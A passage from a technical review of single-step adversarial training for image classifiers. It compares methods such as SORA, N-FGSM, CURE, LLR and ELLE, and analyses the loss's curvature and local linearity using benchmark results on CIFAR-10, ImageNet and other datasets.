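The working algorithm replaces the formula's numerator with a constant, 0.02, and caps the step at 2ε. It also uses a running average of r from earlier batches, so the step size for one batch depends on other images and slightly older weights. Teymourian and colleagues justify this by noting that collapse affects all images at once. Each coordinate then moves from a random start by a random amount between zero and α*, and the algorithm does not clip the result to the l-infinity ball.

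With ε = 8/255, the cap of 2ε applies as long as the average r is above 0.68. In that range, SORA is a noisy single-step attack with an average step of ε per coordinate. If the gradient signs don't depend on the noise, the mean squared length of its perturbations is d·(ε²/3 + 4ε²/3), so they are typically 1.29 times as long as the distance from the ball's center to a corner. Like N-FGSM, SORA trains on very long perturbations without collapsing.

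### PathMNIST and CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10, the curvature rule kept the step size at its maximum throughout training, except in a few early batches. SORA reached 43.83% accuracy under AutoAttack and 79.90% clean accuracy, compared with 43.95% and 79.05% for N-FGSM. These results show that random step sizes work about as well as N-FGSM's larger noise, but not whether adapting to curvature helps.

PathMNIST, a set of small images of colorectal tissue in nine classes, is a real test of the adaptive step size because the step size changed repeatedly during training. SORA reached 35.54% under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 1.90% for N-FGSM, and its clean accuracy was ten points higher. When Teymourian and colleagues removed the adaptive step size, SORA's accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 45.56% to 17.23%. Removing the random sampling of step sizes lowered it only to 45.35%. These results count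 against the idea that variety in the step size prevents collapse, since stopping the step in the right place evidently mattered far more on this dataset.

But the gap between 35.54% and 1.90% exaggerates SORA's advantage, because the other methods kept the settings their inventors recommended, mostly for CIFAR-10, while Teymourian and colleagues chose two of SORA's three settings on PathMNIST. Raising the constant in SORA's step formula from 0.02 to 0.05 cut its accuracy under PGD-10 to 19.90%. N-FGSM also improves with tuning. Halving its step raised its accuracy under PGD-10 from 18.84% to 37.08%, closing most of its gap with SORA.

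On CIFAR-10, however, N-FGSM lost nine points with the same half step. Teymourian and colleagues argue that a method that needs a new search for every dataset isn't really fast. This is a fair point in SORA's favour, since with the same settings on both datasets, SORA took full steps on CIFAR-10 and shorter ones on PathMNIST.

SORA's results are more mixed on data that wasn't used for tuning. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, SORA reached 18.56% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 15.52% for N-FGSM. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes of 64 × 64 photographs, a wide network trained with SORA reached 14.31%, compared with 16.58% for one trained with N-FGSM.

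lp-FGSM sets its step size from a single gradient, which carries no information about curvature. It would therefore shorten its step on a linear loss with unequal slopes, where the full step is best, and take the full step on a sharply curved loss whose slopes happen to be equal at the clean image. SORA measures how the slope changes, which is a more direct basis for shortening a step, but it averages this measurement over images and applies the average after a delay.

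### How single-step methods now compare

Pan and Yao's benchmark doesn't cover SORA or the adaptive Frank-Wolfe method, but it is the best current guide to the other methods. For CIFAR-10, the table gives training time and accuracy under AutoAttack averaged over three seeds.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | Minutes | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 50.49% | 117 | 26.90% | 19.77% |
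| NuAT | 50.10% | 49 | 14.41% | 10.20% |
| LIET | 49.99% | 43 | 26.64% | 19.88% |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.89% | 44 | 26.29% | 19.55% |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 94 | 25.37% | 17.87% |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 32 | 24.86% | 18.79% |
| Random-start FGSM | 43.09% | 32 | 21.42% | 16.33% |

The best single-step methods come within half a point of PGD on both CIFAR datasets in well under half the time. On Tiny-ImageNet, LIET is 0.11 points ahead of PGD, which is within the variation between seeds. The PGD row includes weight averaging, which evaluates a running average of the weights instead of the latest ones. Without it, PGD reached 44.33% on CIFAR-10, so whether single-step training beats PGD depends heavily on which version of PGD is used.

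None of the three leading single-step methods works by adapting the norm or the step size. NuAT penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. FGSM-PGI starts each attack from gradients saved earlier in training. LIET keeps label information out of the attack's starting point or the consistency target to prevent collapse. Mehouachi and Jabari note that the strongest methods generally combine a consistency term with starting the attack away from the clean image, the same combination that raised lp-FGSM to 49.62%.

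NuAT has the highest single-step score on CIFAR-10 but one of the lowest on the other two datasets, so a ranking can depend heavily on the dataset. NuAT's score also varied with the network in Teymourian and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, from 45.90% with one network to 7.13% with a wider one. ELLE, which penalizes nonlinearity in the loss, averaged 32.46% in Pan and Yao's CIFAR-10 runs with a standard deviation of 25 points, so at least one seed must have failed badly. LIET and FGSM-PGI varied by less than 0.2 points on all three datasets. Pan and Yao helped develop LIET, so it would be useful for other groups to repeat the comparison.

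The benchmark tests the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images rather than the final network. This makes sense for anyone who wants a usable model, but it hides collapses in robust accuracy late in training. Plain FGSM scores 37.28% on CIFAR-10 under this rule, but Teymourian and colleagues measured 0.00% for it after 30 epochs.

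## Curvature of the loss before and after adversarial training

Frank-Wolfe distortion and PertAlign each compare gradients at a few points on an attack's path, while the input Hessian describes how the gradient changes in every direction around an image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the Hessian in the same networks before and after adversarial training, then built a curvature penalty to test whether low curvature makes a network robust.

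### Estimating the input Hessian

The input Hessian H has d × d entries:

H_ij = ∂²L / ∂x_i ∂x_j

Multiplying H by a unit vector z gives the rate at which the gradient changes as the image moves along z. If z is an eigenvector, the gradient changes only along z, at a rate equal to the eigenvalue. The loss curves strongly upwards along z if the eigenvalue is large and positive, or strongly downwards if it is large and negative. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call the sorted list of all d eigenvalues the curvature profile.

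For a CIFAR-10 image, H has about 9.4 million entries, so they avoid computing the whole matrix. They estimate its product with a vector from two gradients:

Hz ≈ (∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)) / h

The exact product is the limit as h goes to zero, but they keep h finite, which matters for ReLU networks. The logits of such a network, the class scores it computes before turning them into probabilities, are piecewise linear in the image. Suppose a logit rises with slope 1 up to a kink and with slope 3 after it. Its second derivative is zero on both sides and doesn't exist at the kink, so the exact Hessian never registers the change. A finite step across the kink gives (3 − 1)/h. (The loss does have some curvature inside each linear piece, because the function that turns logits into a loss is itself curved.)

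An attack also moves the input a finite distance, so the change in the gradient over a similar distance is more relevant than its change in an infinitesimal neighbourhood. But the estimate depends on the step size h, and it misses any change in the gradient that reverses within one step.

### How much curvature falls

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took ResNet-18 networks trained on clean images and fine-tuned them on adversarial examples, for 20 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 10 on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. They generated the examples with DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly linearises the classifier to find a small perturbation that changes its decision. Fine-tuning isolates the effect of adversarial examples better than training from scratch, but adding a control network trained for the same number of extra epochs on clean images would have isolated it better still.

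The curvature profile of the original networks, averaged over 100 test images, had a few large eigenvalues and thousands close to zero. Fine-tuning greatly reduced the large ones on both datasets.

Later measurements also found lower curvature after adversarial training, but they show that the gradient shrinks too. Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, measured the Hessian's spectral norm, its largest eigenvalue in absolute value. On CIFAR-100 it averaged 6,062 for a standard ResNet-18 and 501 for an adversarially trained one, while the gradient's l2 norm fell from 19.7 to 8.0. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, found a much larger drop for a Swin Transformer on ImageNet, from an average of about a million to 0.75. The standard deviation for the standard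 network was ten times the mean, so a few images probably account for much of that average.

Dividing a loss by ten divides both its gradient and its Hessian by ten without making its shape any straighter. To separate changes in shape from changes in scale, Srinivas and colleagues divide the Hessian's norm by the gradient's norm and call the result normalised curvature. With adversarial training, it fell from 271 to 64 in their comparison and from about 10,000 to 2.2 on ImageNet, so curvature dropped by more than smaller gradients alone would explain.

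### Weak attacks that work nearly as well as strong ones

If the gradient changes little around an image, recomputing it during an attack should make the attack only slightly stronger. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 network with four attacks at ε = 4/255, half the usual size.

| Attack | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 38.0% | 61.0% |
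| DeepFool | 11.0% | 57.5% |
| PGD-7 | 0.5% | 57.2% |
| PGD-20 | 0.2% | 56.9% |

Replacing FGSM with PGD-20 lowered accuracy by 37.8 points on the original network, but by only 4.1 points after fine-tuning. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note the paradox that robust networks are in one sense easier to fool, since a simple attack works nearly as well on them as a complex one. This result is consistent with the long perturbations that Frank-Wolfe finds on robust networks.

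A small gap between attacks does not establish robustness. All four attacks use gradients, so the gap would also be small if misleading gradients weakened them all equally.

### A bound on the smallest fooling perturbation

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also derived how curvature should affect robustness when the loss is quadratic near the image. Let t be the loss at which the network's decision changes. With two classes, t is log 2, the loss when the true class has a probability of one half. To change the decision, a perturbation has to raise the loss by c = t − L(x).

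A perturbation r of l2 length α raises the loss by g·r + ½·rᵀHr. The linear part can't exceed ‖g‖α, which it reaches when r points along the gradient. If ν is the largest eigenvalue of H, assumed positive, the quadratic part can't exceed ½να², which it reaches when r points along the matching eigenvector u. So r can fool the network only if

‖g‖α + ½να² ≥ c

Solving for α gives the lower bound:

α ≥ (√(‖g‖² + 2νc) − ‖g‖) / ν

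As ν approaches zero, the right-hand side approaches c/‖g‖, the distance needed to climb a straight slope. With ‖g‖ = c = 1, the bound takes these values:

| Largest curvature ν | Calculation | Smallest fooling length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/1 | 1 |
| 4 | (√9 − 1)/4 | 0.5 |
| 24 | (√49 − 1)/24 | 0.25 |

The first four units of curvature halve the distance, and it takes another 20 to halve it again.

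#### When the bound is exact

The two inequalities can hold with equality for the same perturbation only if g and u are parallel. In that case, the lower bound is the exact length of the smallest fooling perturbation. Otherwise, the true length may be greater, but it can't exceed the length an attacker needs when moving only along u. This upper bound has the same formula as the lower bound, with |g·u| in place of ‖g‖.

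Over 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the cosine between g and u averaged 0.43 before fine-tuning and 0.90 after. Two random directions would have a cosine of about 0.02. In the example with ν = 4, the smallest fooling length lies between 0.50 and 0.61 if the cosine is 0.43, and between 0.50 and 0.52 if it is 0.90.

The shape of the cross-entropy loss may explain much of this alignment. Suppose there are two classes, the true one has probability p, and the difference between the logits is locally linear with slope vector w. The gradient of the loss is then −(1 − p)w, and its Hessian is p(1 − p)wwᵀ. The loss curves only along w, which is parallel to the gradient, so the alignment is perfect. The rise to 0.90 could mean that fine-tuning removed much of the curvature in the logits, so that most of what remains comes from the loss function.

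#### What the bound assumes

The quadratic approximation has to hold all the way to the fooling perturbation, so a Hessian measured at the clean image gives no guarantee if the loss curves more sharply farther out. The threshold of log 2 is also right only for two classes. With ten classes, the true class can have a probability below one half and still be the most likely, so the lower bound remains valid but conservative, and the upper bound no longer applies.

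The theorem gives a lower bound on l2 length. An l2 length of at least α implies an l-infinity norm of at least α/√d, so on CIFAR-10 an l2 bound of 0.5 guarantees an l-infinity norm of only 0.009. The true l-infinity distance could be much greater, so the theorem explains the direction of the effect better than its size under the usual attacks.

Finally, higher curvature means a lower bound only if the gradient and the loss gap stay the same. Starting from ν = 4 and ‖g‖ = c = 1, halving the curvature alone raises the bound from 0.50 to 0.62, while halving the gradient alone raises it to 0.59. Halving both raises it to 0.78. Since adversarial training reduces both, we can't tell from the theorem which reduction matters more in a real network.

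### A penalty that lowers curvature

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then lowered curvature without training on adversarial examples. Their method, curvature regularisation (CURE), starts from the sum of the squared eigenvalues of H. This sum equals the average of ‖Hz‖² when the entries of z are independent standard Gaussians, so one could in principle estimate it by sampling random directions.

That would take many gradients per image. But only a few eigenvalues are large, and the gradient tends to point towards the direction with the largest one. CURE therefore uses a single direction, the signed gradient scaled to unit length, and adds this penalty to the loss on clean images:

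γ · ‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖²

The point x + hz lies on the line from the clean image to the FGSM corner, so CURE penalises the sharp bends in the loss along that line that let a network fit FGSM examples in training without becoming robust.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned standard networks with CURE for 20 epochs, raising the distance h from 0 to 1.5 over the first five. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a distance of 1.5 is 86% of the way to the FGSM corner at ε = 8/255. The paper gives the pixel range as 0 to 255, which would make it less than 1% of the way and would fit poorly with the aim of measuring changes at a larger scale.

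The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy on clean images and under PGD-20 at ε = 8/255.

| Training | ResNet-18, PGD-20 | Wide ResNet, PGD-20 | ResNet-18, clean | Wide ResNet, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.9% | 94.6% |
| CURE | 36.3% | 41.4% | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| Adversarial | 43.7% | 45.8% | 79.4% | 87.3% |

CURE made both networks far more robust, though it fell 7.4 points short of adversarial training on the smaller network and 4.4 points short on the wide one. On SVHN, it reached 28.4% under PGD-10 at ε = 12/255, compared with a published 33% for adversarial training. The CIFAR-10 figures for adversarial training also come from earlier work, by Mądry and colleagues, so differences in training may account for some of the gaps. CURE needed only two backward passes per update, while training on a strong attack needed about ten.

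#### Checks for gradient masking

A penalty on gradients could produce a network that misleads gradient-based attacks, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran longer attacks on the wide network. Its accuracy was 41.1% under both PGD-40 and PGD-100, 0.3 points lower than under PGD-20. They also used SPSA, which estimates gradients from the loss at random nearby points, without backpropagation. Accuracy under SPSA was 44.5%, so SPSA was weaker than PGD, as expected if PGD's gradients are informative. On a batch of 1,000 images, the two attacks reached similar losses on all but a few, where SPSA did better.

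These checks make severe masking unlikely, but they don't establish the exact level of robustness because they predate AutoAttack. Others later re-evaluated CURE.

#### What caused the improvement

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues conclude that lower curvature is the main reason adversarial training works, not a by-product. CURE is good evidence that substantial robustness doesn't require training on adversarial examples, but it doesn't isolate curvature as the cause. Halving every gradient would cut CURE's penalty to a quarter, even if the gradients' directions varied just as much. GradAlign avoids this problem because it uses the cosine between gradients, which doesn't depend on their size.

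Srinivas and colleagues' results suggest that the loophole matters. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 and tested them against PGD attacks with an l2 norm of at most 0.1. One of their methods lowers curvature through the network's design and a penalty on its layers, without constraining the size of the gradient.

| Training | Gradient norm | Normalised curvature | Accuracy under attack |
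|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.7 | 271 | 37.6% |
| Low-curvature design | 22.0 | 70 | 39.7% |
| CURE | 8.9 | 116 | 61.3% |
| Penalty on gradient norm | 8.9 | 89 | 61.1% |
| Low-curvature design and gradient penalty | 9.9 | 25 | 63.4% |
| Adversarial | 8.0 | 64 | 64.7% |

The low-curvature design cut normalised curvature by about three quarters but added only two points of robust accuracy. CURE cut it by less and added almost 24 points, nearly the same gain as directly penalising the gradient norm. In this experiment, smaller gradients seem to explain most of CURE's benefit.

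The same may not hold for longer perturbations. An l2 cap of 0.1 is only 6% of the distance to a corner of the 8/255 ball, and the quadratic term of the loss grows with the square of the distance. Srinivas and colleagues argue that robustness requires both small gradients and low curvature, since a small gradient at the clean image gives little protection if it grows quickly nearby. Adding the low-curvature design to the gradient penalty gained 2.3 points at a cap of 0.1 and 4.6 points at 0.2, which supports this.

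#### Why CURE may fall short

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that CURE and adversarial fine-tuning produced very similar curvature profiles. They suggest that CURE's lower accuracy may come from higher-order effects that a quadratic approximation misses, or from poor settings for h and γ. However, the comparison is limited because the curvature profiles for adversarial training came from their DeepFool-trained network, while the accuracies came from the training of Mądry and colleagues.

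Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues compared two more closely matched networks. They trained one Swin Transformer with PGD-3 and another with a penalty on the size of the gradient at clean images. At those images, both networks had an average gradient norm of 0.31, and their Hessian norms were nearly equal, at 0.75 and 0.79. The adversarially trained network was still more accurate under AutoAttack at ε = 4/255, at 56.2% compared with 51.6%.

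The difference appeared when Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues moved from each clean image towards a PGD-5 perturbation of it. Normalised curvature rose much more sharply in the gradient-penalised network, and its gradient and loss also grew larger. They suggest that the penalty may overfit to the geometry at clean images. CURE compares gradients at two points instead of using one, but it could have a similar weakness elsewhere in the ball. Higher-order effects are therefore a plausible explanation for CURE's shortfall, though the experiments did not include the same measurements of CURE's network.

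### Too little curvature in the activation function

Curvature in a network's logits comes from its activation functions, so using smoother ones is another way to lower it. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) derives the input Hessian of a two-layer network and shows that it depends directly on the activation's second derivative. The paper concludes that sharply curved activations should reduce robustness.

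Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, found that too little curvature in the activation function can reduce robustness. They varied its largest second derivative and trained networks with three adversarial methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255 was highest for values between 4 and 10 and fell on either side. They attribute the drop below 4 to activations too close to linear for the network to learn complex functions.

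This doesn't contradict Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' theorem, which compares images with the same loss gap and gradient. A network that can't learn the task well may have both low curvature and a small loss gap. Yu and colleagues attribute the drop above 10 to a sharper loss in the weights. They measured the weight Hessian, so their results don't show how input curvature changed. They also trained only one network per setting, so the boundaries of the best range are approximate.

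### When gradients look less stable

A saliency map shows how strongly each pixel affects a classifier's output, and the simplest kind uses the size of the input gradient. If adversarial training makes the gradient steadier, saliency maps should change less when the image changes slightly. Two papers from 2026 appear to reach opposite conclusions about whether they do.

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, found that when they added Gaussian noise to an image without changing the predicted class, saliency maps changed less for adversarially trained networks than for networks with standard training. But adversarial training worsened a measure called relative output stability, for which lower is better. For gradient maps on CIFAR-10 it rose from 2.33 to 2.55, and it also rose on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and on a dataset of clothing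 images.

Relative output stability divides the relative change in the map by the change in the logits, then takes the largest such ratio among nearby images with the same predicted class. Suppose a small perturbation changes a standard network's map by 60% and its logits by 3, for a ratio of 0.2. If the same perturbation changes a robust network's map by 30% and its logits by 1, the ratio is 0.3. The robust network gets the worse score even though its map changed half as much, because its logits changed only a third as much.

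The measure also divides each pixel's change by that pixel's original value, so pixels with gradients near zero can dominate it. Adversarial training made the maps sparser, concentrating more of their total in fewer pixels. Nearly flat coordinates cause a similar problem for Frank-Wolfe distortion. Bhusal and colleagues also used gradients of the predicted class's logit, whereas Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used gradients of the loss. The higher score is therefore compatible with a lower input Hessian.

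Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, used a measure closer to Hessian curvature. They searched near each image for the perturbation that most changed the direction of the log-probability's gradient, with a penalty for changing the network's predictions. On ImageNette, adversarial training lowered the average score from 0.61 to 0.21 for a ResNet-50, and from 0.11 to 0.08 for a vision transformer. If the penalty is negligible, the ResNet's scores correspond to turns of about 36 and 12 degrees. The score measures only changes in the gradient's direction, while the Hessian also reflects changes in its size.

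Other results in the same comparison show that a classifier can have a stable gradient and still be inaccurate. When Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced the ResNet's activations with smoother ones after training, its score fell to 0.00, but its clean accuracy also fell, to 10%, the level of guessing. A standard ResNet trained with a well-chosen large learning rate scored 0.10, lower than the adversarially trained one, with 83% clean accuracy.

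### Straighter paths inside the network

Using short videos, Harrington, DuTell and colleagues (2023) found in *Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations* that adversarial training can also straighten a network's internal representations. They recorded a layer's activations for each frame and joined them into a path. Curvature here means the average angle between consecutive steps of the path, so a path with zero curvature is a straight line.

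Standard object-recognition networks made the path more curved than it was in the original pixels. Adversarial training always lowered this curvature near the networks' output, usually to below that of the pixels. Among networks trained on CIFAR-10, those with straighter paths tended to have higher accuracy under one of AutoAttack's attacks.

Straightness of this kind is different from low Hessian curvature. Suppose three frames lie at (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0), so the path turns by 90 degrees. A linear map that keeps only the first coordinate gives 0, 1, 2, which is straight, while one that keeps only the second gives 0, 1, 0, which reverses direction. Both maps have zero second derivatives everywhere. Straightness therefore depends on which changes between frames a layer keeps. The frames of a natural video can also be much further apart than the points in an l-infinity ball.

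The effect also depends on the task. Adversarial training lowered path curvature only slightly in networks that label every pixel of an image, and their paths stayed more curved than that of the original video. Harrington and colleagues expected this because the output of these networks has to follow objects as they move. They also tested a network whose first layers imitate the early visual cortex. Earlier work had found it more robust than a standard network, but the path was far more curved in its later layers than in pixel space. Straight paths are a common result of adversarial training for recognition, but a network can gain some robustness without them.

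## Local linearity and the number of attack steps

The CURE penalty compares the gradient at two points on one line, so it can miss curvature in the loss elsewhere in the l-infinity ball. A stricter measure of smoothness is the largest error of a linear approximation to the loss anywhere in the ball. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) found in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* that adversarial training keeps this error small only if the training attack takes enough steps.

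### The local linearity measure

Let g be the input gradient at x. The linear prediction for the loss at x + δ is L(x) + g·δ, and its largest error is the local linearity measure:

γ(ε, x) = max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of |L(x + δ) − L(x) − g·δ|

The measure is zero for a linear loss, no matter how steep it is. Unlike the Hessian, it also captures the kinks in ReLU networks and curvature that appears only far from the clean image.

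The measure limits how much an attack can achieve. Adding and subtracting g·δ gives

L(x + δ) − L(x) = g·δ + [L(x + δ) − L(x) − g·δ]

The bracket is at most γ in absolute value, so by the triangle inequality

|L(x + δ) − L(x)| ≤ |g·δ| + γ(ε, x)

The first term is the change that the gradient predicts, which can't exceed ε‖g‖₁. The second is the linearity error. For the single-coordinate loss 5t, γ is zero and the whole rise of 0.16 at the cap of 8/255 comes from the first term. For 500t², the slope at the clean input is zero and the whole rise of 0.49 comes from γ.

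Qin and colleagues estimated γ by searching for the worst δ with 50 steps of PGD. This search can miss the worst point, so the estimate may be too low but not too high.

### Training with one to sixteen steps

They trained a Wide-ResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, varying the number of PGD steps in the training attack, and tracked γ on the training images.

| PGD steps in training | Typical size of γ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
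|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 84.42% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 10 | 83.67% | 0.0% |
| 4 | 0.1 | 87.70% | 45.91% |
| 8 | 0.1 | 87.20% | 46.03% |
| 16 | 0.1 | 86.78% | 46.14% |

Guessing uniformly among ten classes gives a cross-entropy loss of about 2.3, so a linear prediction of the loss that can be wrong by 10 is useless. Training on perturbed images therefore doesn't smooth the loss by itself. If the attack is too weak to find the places where the loss bends upwards, training doesn't flatten them.

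Li and Yu (2022), in *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization*, saw the same contrast over time. The linearity error jumped when FGSM training collapsed but stayed negligible throughout training with TRADES, a multi-step method that penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images.

The effect of attack strength looks more like a threshold than a steady trend. Going from four attack steps to sixteen added only 0.23 points of robust accuracy. Both networks with a large γ had also lost all their robustness, so the experiment mostly compares networks whose training collapsed with networks whose training didn't.

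Andriushchenko and Flammarion's two-step PGD training stayed robust at the same ε, so two steps can be enough. The optimiser may explain some of the difference. For CIFAR-10, Qin and colleagues describe training attacks that use Adam, which averages past gradients, with a step size of 0.1. This is over three times ε, so the first step lands on a corner. If the gradient in a coordinate then changes sign but keeps its size, Adam with its usual settings moves that coordinate back by only about 0.005, a sixth of ε. A two-step attack of this kind would often end close to where a one-step attack does, but the step-count experiment may not have used these settings.

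### A penalty on the linearity error

If extra attack steps help by making the loss linear, a direct penalty on nonlinearity might achieve the same with fewer steps. The local linearity regulariser (LLR) adds both terms of the bound to the loss on clean images:

L(x) + λ·γ(ε, x) + μ·|g·δ*|

Here δ* is the perturbation with the largest linearity error, and λ and μ set the strength of the two penalties. For each batch, training proceeds as follows:

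1. Pick a random δ in the ball.
2. Take a few PGD steps that increase the linearity error.
3. Compute both penalties at the δ* this search has found, add the clean loss and update the weights.

The search follows the change in the input gradient, ∇L(x + δ) − g, up to its sign, whereas an ordinary attack follows the gradient itself. This change is zero at the clean image, so the search needs a random start.

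LLR can act like adversarial training as well as a smoothness penalty, because when the loss at x + δ* is above the linear prediction, one way to shrink the error is to lower that loss.

With μ set to zero and two search steps, LLR gave 44.50% robust accuracy on a slightly narrower network, compared with 0.00% for two-step adversarial training. LLR's γ values on test images were similar to those after 20-step adversarial training. With one search step, LLR reached only 1.60% robust accuracy, so it also fails when the search is too weak.

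### How LLR compares with adversarial training

For their main CIFAR-10 comparison, Qin and colleagues retrained the competing methods with the same network (Wide-ResNet-28-8) and activation function (softplus, a smooth version of ReLU). Their strongest attack tries to raise each wrong class's score above the true class's in turn, with 200 steps and 20 random restarts. The untargeted attack raises only the score of the leading wrong class.

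| Training method | Clean | Untargeted attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLR | 86.83% | 52.99% | 51.13% |
| TRADES | 87.40% | 50.46% | 49.48% |
| Adversarial training | 85.11% | 53.96% | 48.79% |
| CURE | 84.31% | 47.28% | 45.43% |

Adversarial training scores higher than LLR under the untargeted attack, but its score drops by 5.2 points under the strongest attack, while LLR's drops by only 1.9. Qin and colleagues suggest that standard adversarial training may leave some gradient masking. LLR saved no attack steps on this network because it used ten.

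On ImageNet, training a ResNet-152 took 7 hours with two-step LLR and 36 hours with thirty-step adversarial training, both on 128 cores of Google's TPU chips. At ε = 4/255, the LLR model reached 47.0% accuracy under the untargeted attack and 72.7% on clean images, compared with 39.7% and 69.2% for the adversarially trained model.

Qin and colleagues tested only the first 1,000 images, which gives the 47.0% a standard error of about 1.6 points. Sampling error alone can't plausibly explain LLR's 7.3-point lead. But they left out the strongest attack, which changed the ranking on CIFAR-10, because looping over 1,000 classes would have taken days. Including it might well have widened LLR's lead, but nobody can tell from the published numbers.

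At 16/255, LLR lost its advantage. It needed ten steps and reached 6.1%, compared with 6.3% for adversarial training, and its clean accuracy was 13 points lower. Qin and colleagues argue that perturbations this large visibly alter the image, so it isn't clear how a robust classifier should handle them.

#### Later evaluation

LLR's CIFAR-10 result has held up unusually well. The original paper reported 52.81% robust accuracy for its best network, a deeper Wide-ResNet-40-8. Croce and Hein measured 52.84% with AutoAttack, at a time when AutoAttack was lowering nearly every other published figure. The two results match closely because the original evaluation was very thorough. The score is now ordinary, slightly below the leaderboard average that Bunzel found.

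CURE's published networks lost more. AutoAttack lowered the wide network's accuracy by 2.9 points to 38.50% and the ResNet-18's by 2.6 points to 33.70%. In the same tests, the wide network was 5.5 points behind the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, rather than 4.4. But some of CURE's shortfall came from its training recipe. Under Qin and colleagues' strongest attack, the published CURE network was 7.0 points behind the published adversarially trained one, but the gap was 3.4 points after they retrained networks with both methods.

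The ImageNet figure has had less scrutiny, since Croce and Hein didn't test the network behind it. Other adversarially trained networks have since surpassed it. *Smooth Adversarial Training* (2020) replaced ReLU with smoother activations and beat the previous best robustness on ImageNet by 11.6 points. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues list a large Swin Transformer, adversarially trained by others, with 59.56% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. These networks differ from the ResNet-152 in much more than the training method, so their better results don't show a flaw in LLR.

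### Estimating linearity without gradients

LLR's penalty, like those of CURE and GradAlign, contains the input gradient. Each weight update therefore requires differentiating through a gradient (double backpropagation), which is slow.

Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting*, avoid it with a penalty called ELLE. It uses the fact that a linear function takes its average value halfway between two points. For each image, ELLE draws two random points a and b in the ball and a random fraction α, and sets c = (1 − α)·a + α·b. The penalty is the square of

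L(c) − (1 − α)·L(a) − α·L(b)

This takes three forward passes and no input gradient, so ordinary backpropagation is enough. A Taylor expansion around c shows that the difference is approximately −½·α(1 − α)·vᵀHv, where v = a − b and H is the input Hessian at c. For the loss 500t² with a = −0.02, b = 0.02 and α = ½, the loss is 0.2 at both ends and zero in the middle, so the difference is −0.2, as the formula predicts.

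ELLE adds a penalty to FGSM training. A CIFAR-10 run with ELLE took 6.29 minutes, compared with 5.06 for FGSM alone and 15.89 for GradAlign. ELLE also needs extra memory for the three added points. A variant, ELLE-A, applies the full penalty only after the linearity error becomes unusually high, then lets the penalty decay. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Training method | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
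|---|---|---|
| ELLE | 42.78% | 18.28% |
| ELLE-A | 44.32% | 18.03% |
| GradAlign | 44.66% | 17.46% |
| CURE | 43.60% | 18.25% |
| Simplified LLR | 42.18% | 16.92% |
| PGD-10 | 46.95% | 24.77% |

The LLR row isn't a fair test of the original method, because Abad Rocamora and colleagues chose δ at random instead of searching for the worst one. N-FGSM, which only adds noise, did better than all the other single-step methods in the table, with 44.81% and 20.59%.

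ELLE's advantage is clearest in long runs with large perturbations. After 200 epochs at ε = 26/255, a wide network trained with N-FGSM had collapsed to 0.00% accuracy under PGD-20, while one trained with ELLE had 14.25%. At ε = 8/255, N-FGSM was still ahead by 2.5 percentage points.

ELLE's results were less encouraging in an independent benchmark by Pan and Yao. Training with ELLE took 47% longer than with FGSM and about half as long as with GradAlign. However, its accuracy under AutoAttack varied enormously between the three seeds. Accuracy under PGD-50 varied less, averaging 47.19% with a standard deviation of 8.8 points. If two of the seeds gave equal results, the third must have scored about 37% under PGD-50 and only 3% under AutoAttack. That would be severe gradient masking, which a linearity penalty should prevent. ELLE's measure may also be slow to react, since it responded later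 than PertAlign and GradAlign's cosine when Teymourian and colleagues monitored a collapsing FGSM run.

### Whether linearity is enough

Qin and colleagues argue that a small γ, together with a small clean loss, is sufficient for robustness, although linearity by itself would seem to help an attacker because FGSM can easily exploit a steep linear loss. Their proof uses a quadratic approximation, but a shorter argument doesn't need one.

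Cross-entropy loss is never negative. Consider the corner opposite to FGSM's, δ = −ε·sign(g), where the linear prediction is L(x) − ε‖g‖₁. The true loss there is at most γ above the prediction and can't be below zero, so

ε‖g‖₁ ≤ L(x) + γ

Putting this into the bound on adversarial loss gives, for every δ in the ball,

L(x + δ) ≤ 2·(L(x) + γ)

A perfectly linear loss can therefore at most double, so the probability of the true class can fall no lower than its square. This means a linear loss can be steep only where the network already assigns the true class a probability well below 1. For example, a probability of 0.9 can fall only to 0.81, but a probability of 0.6 can fall to 0.36, which is low enough that the network may predict another class.

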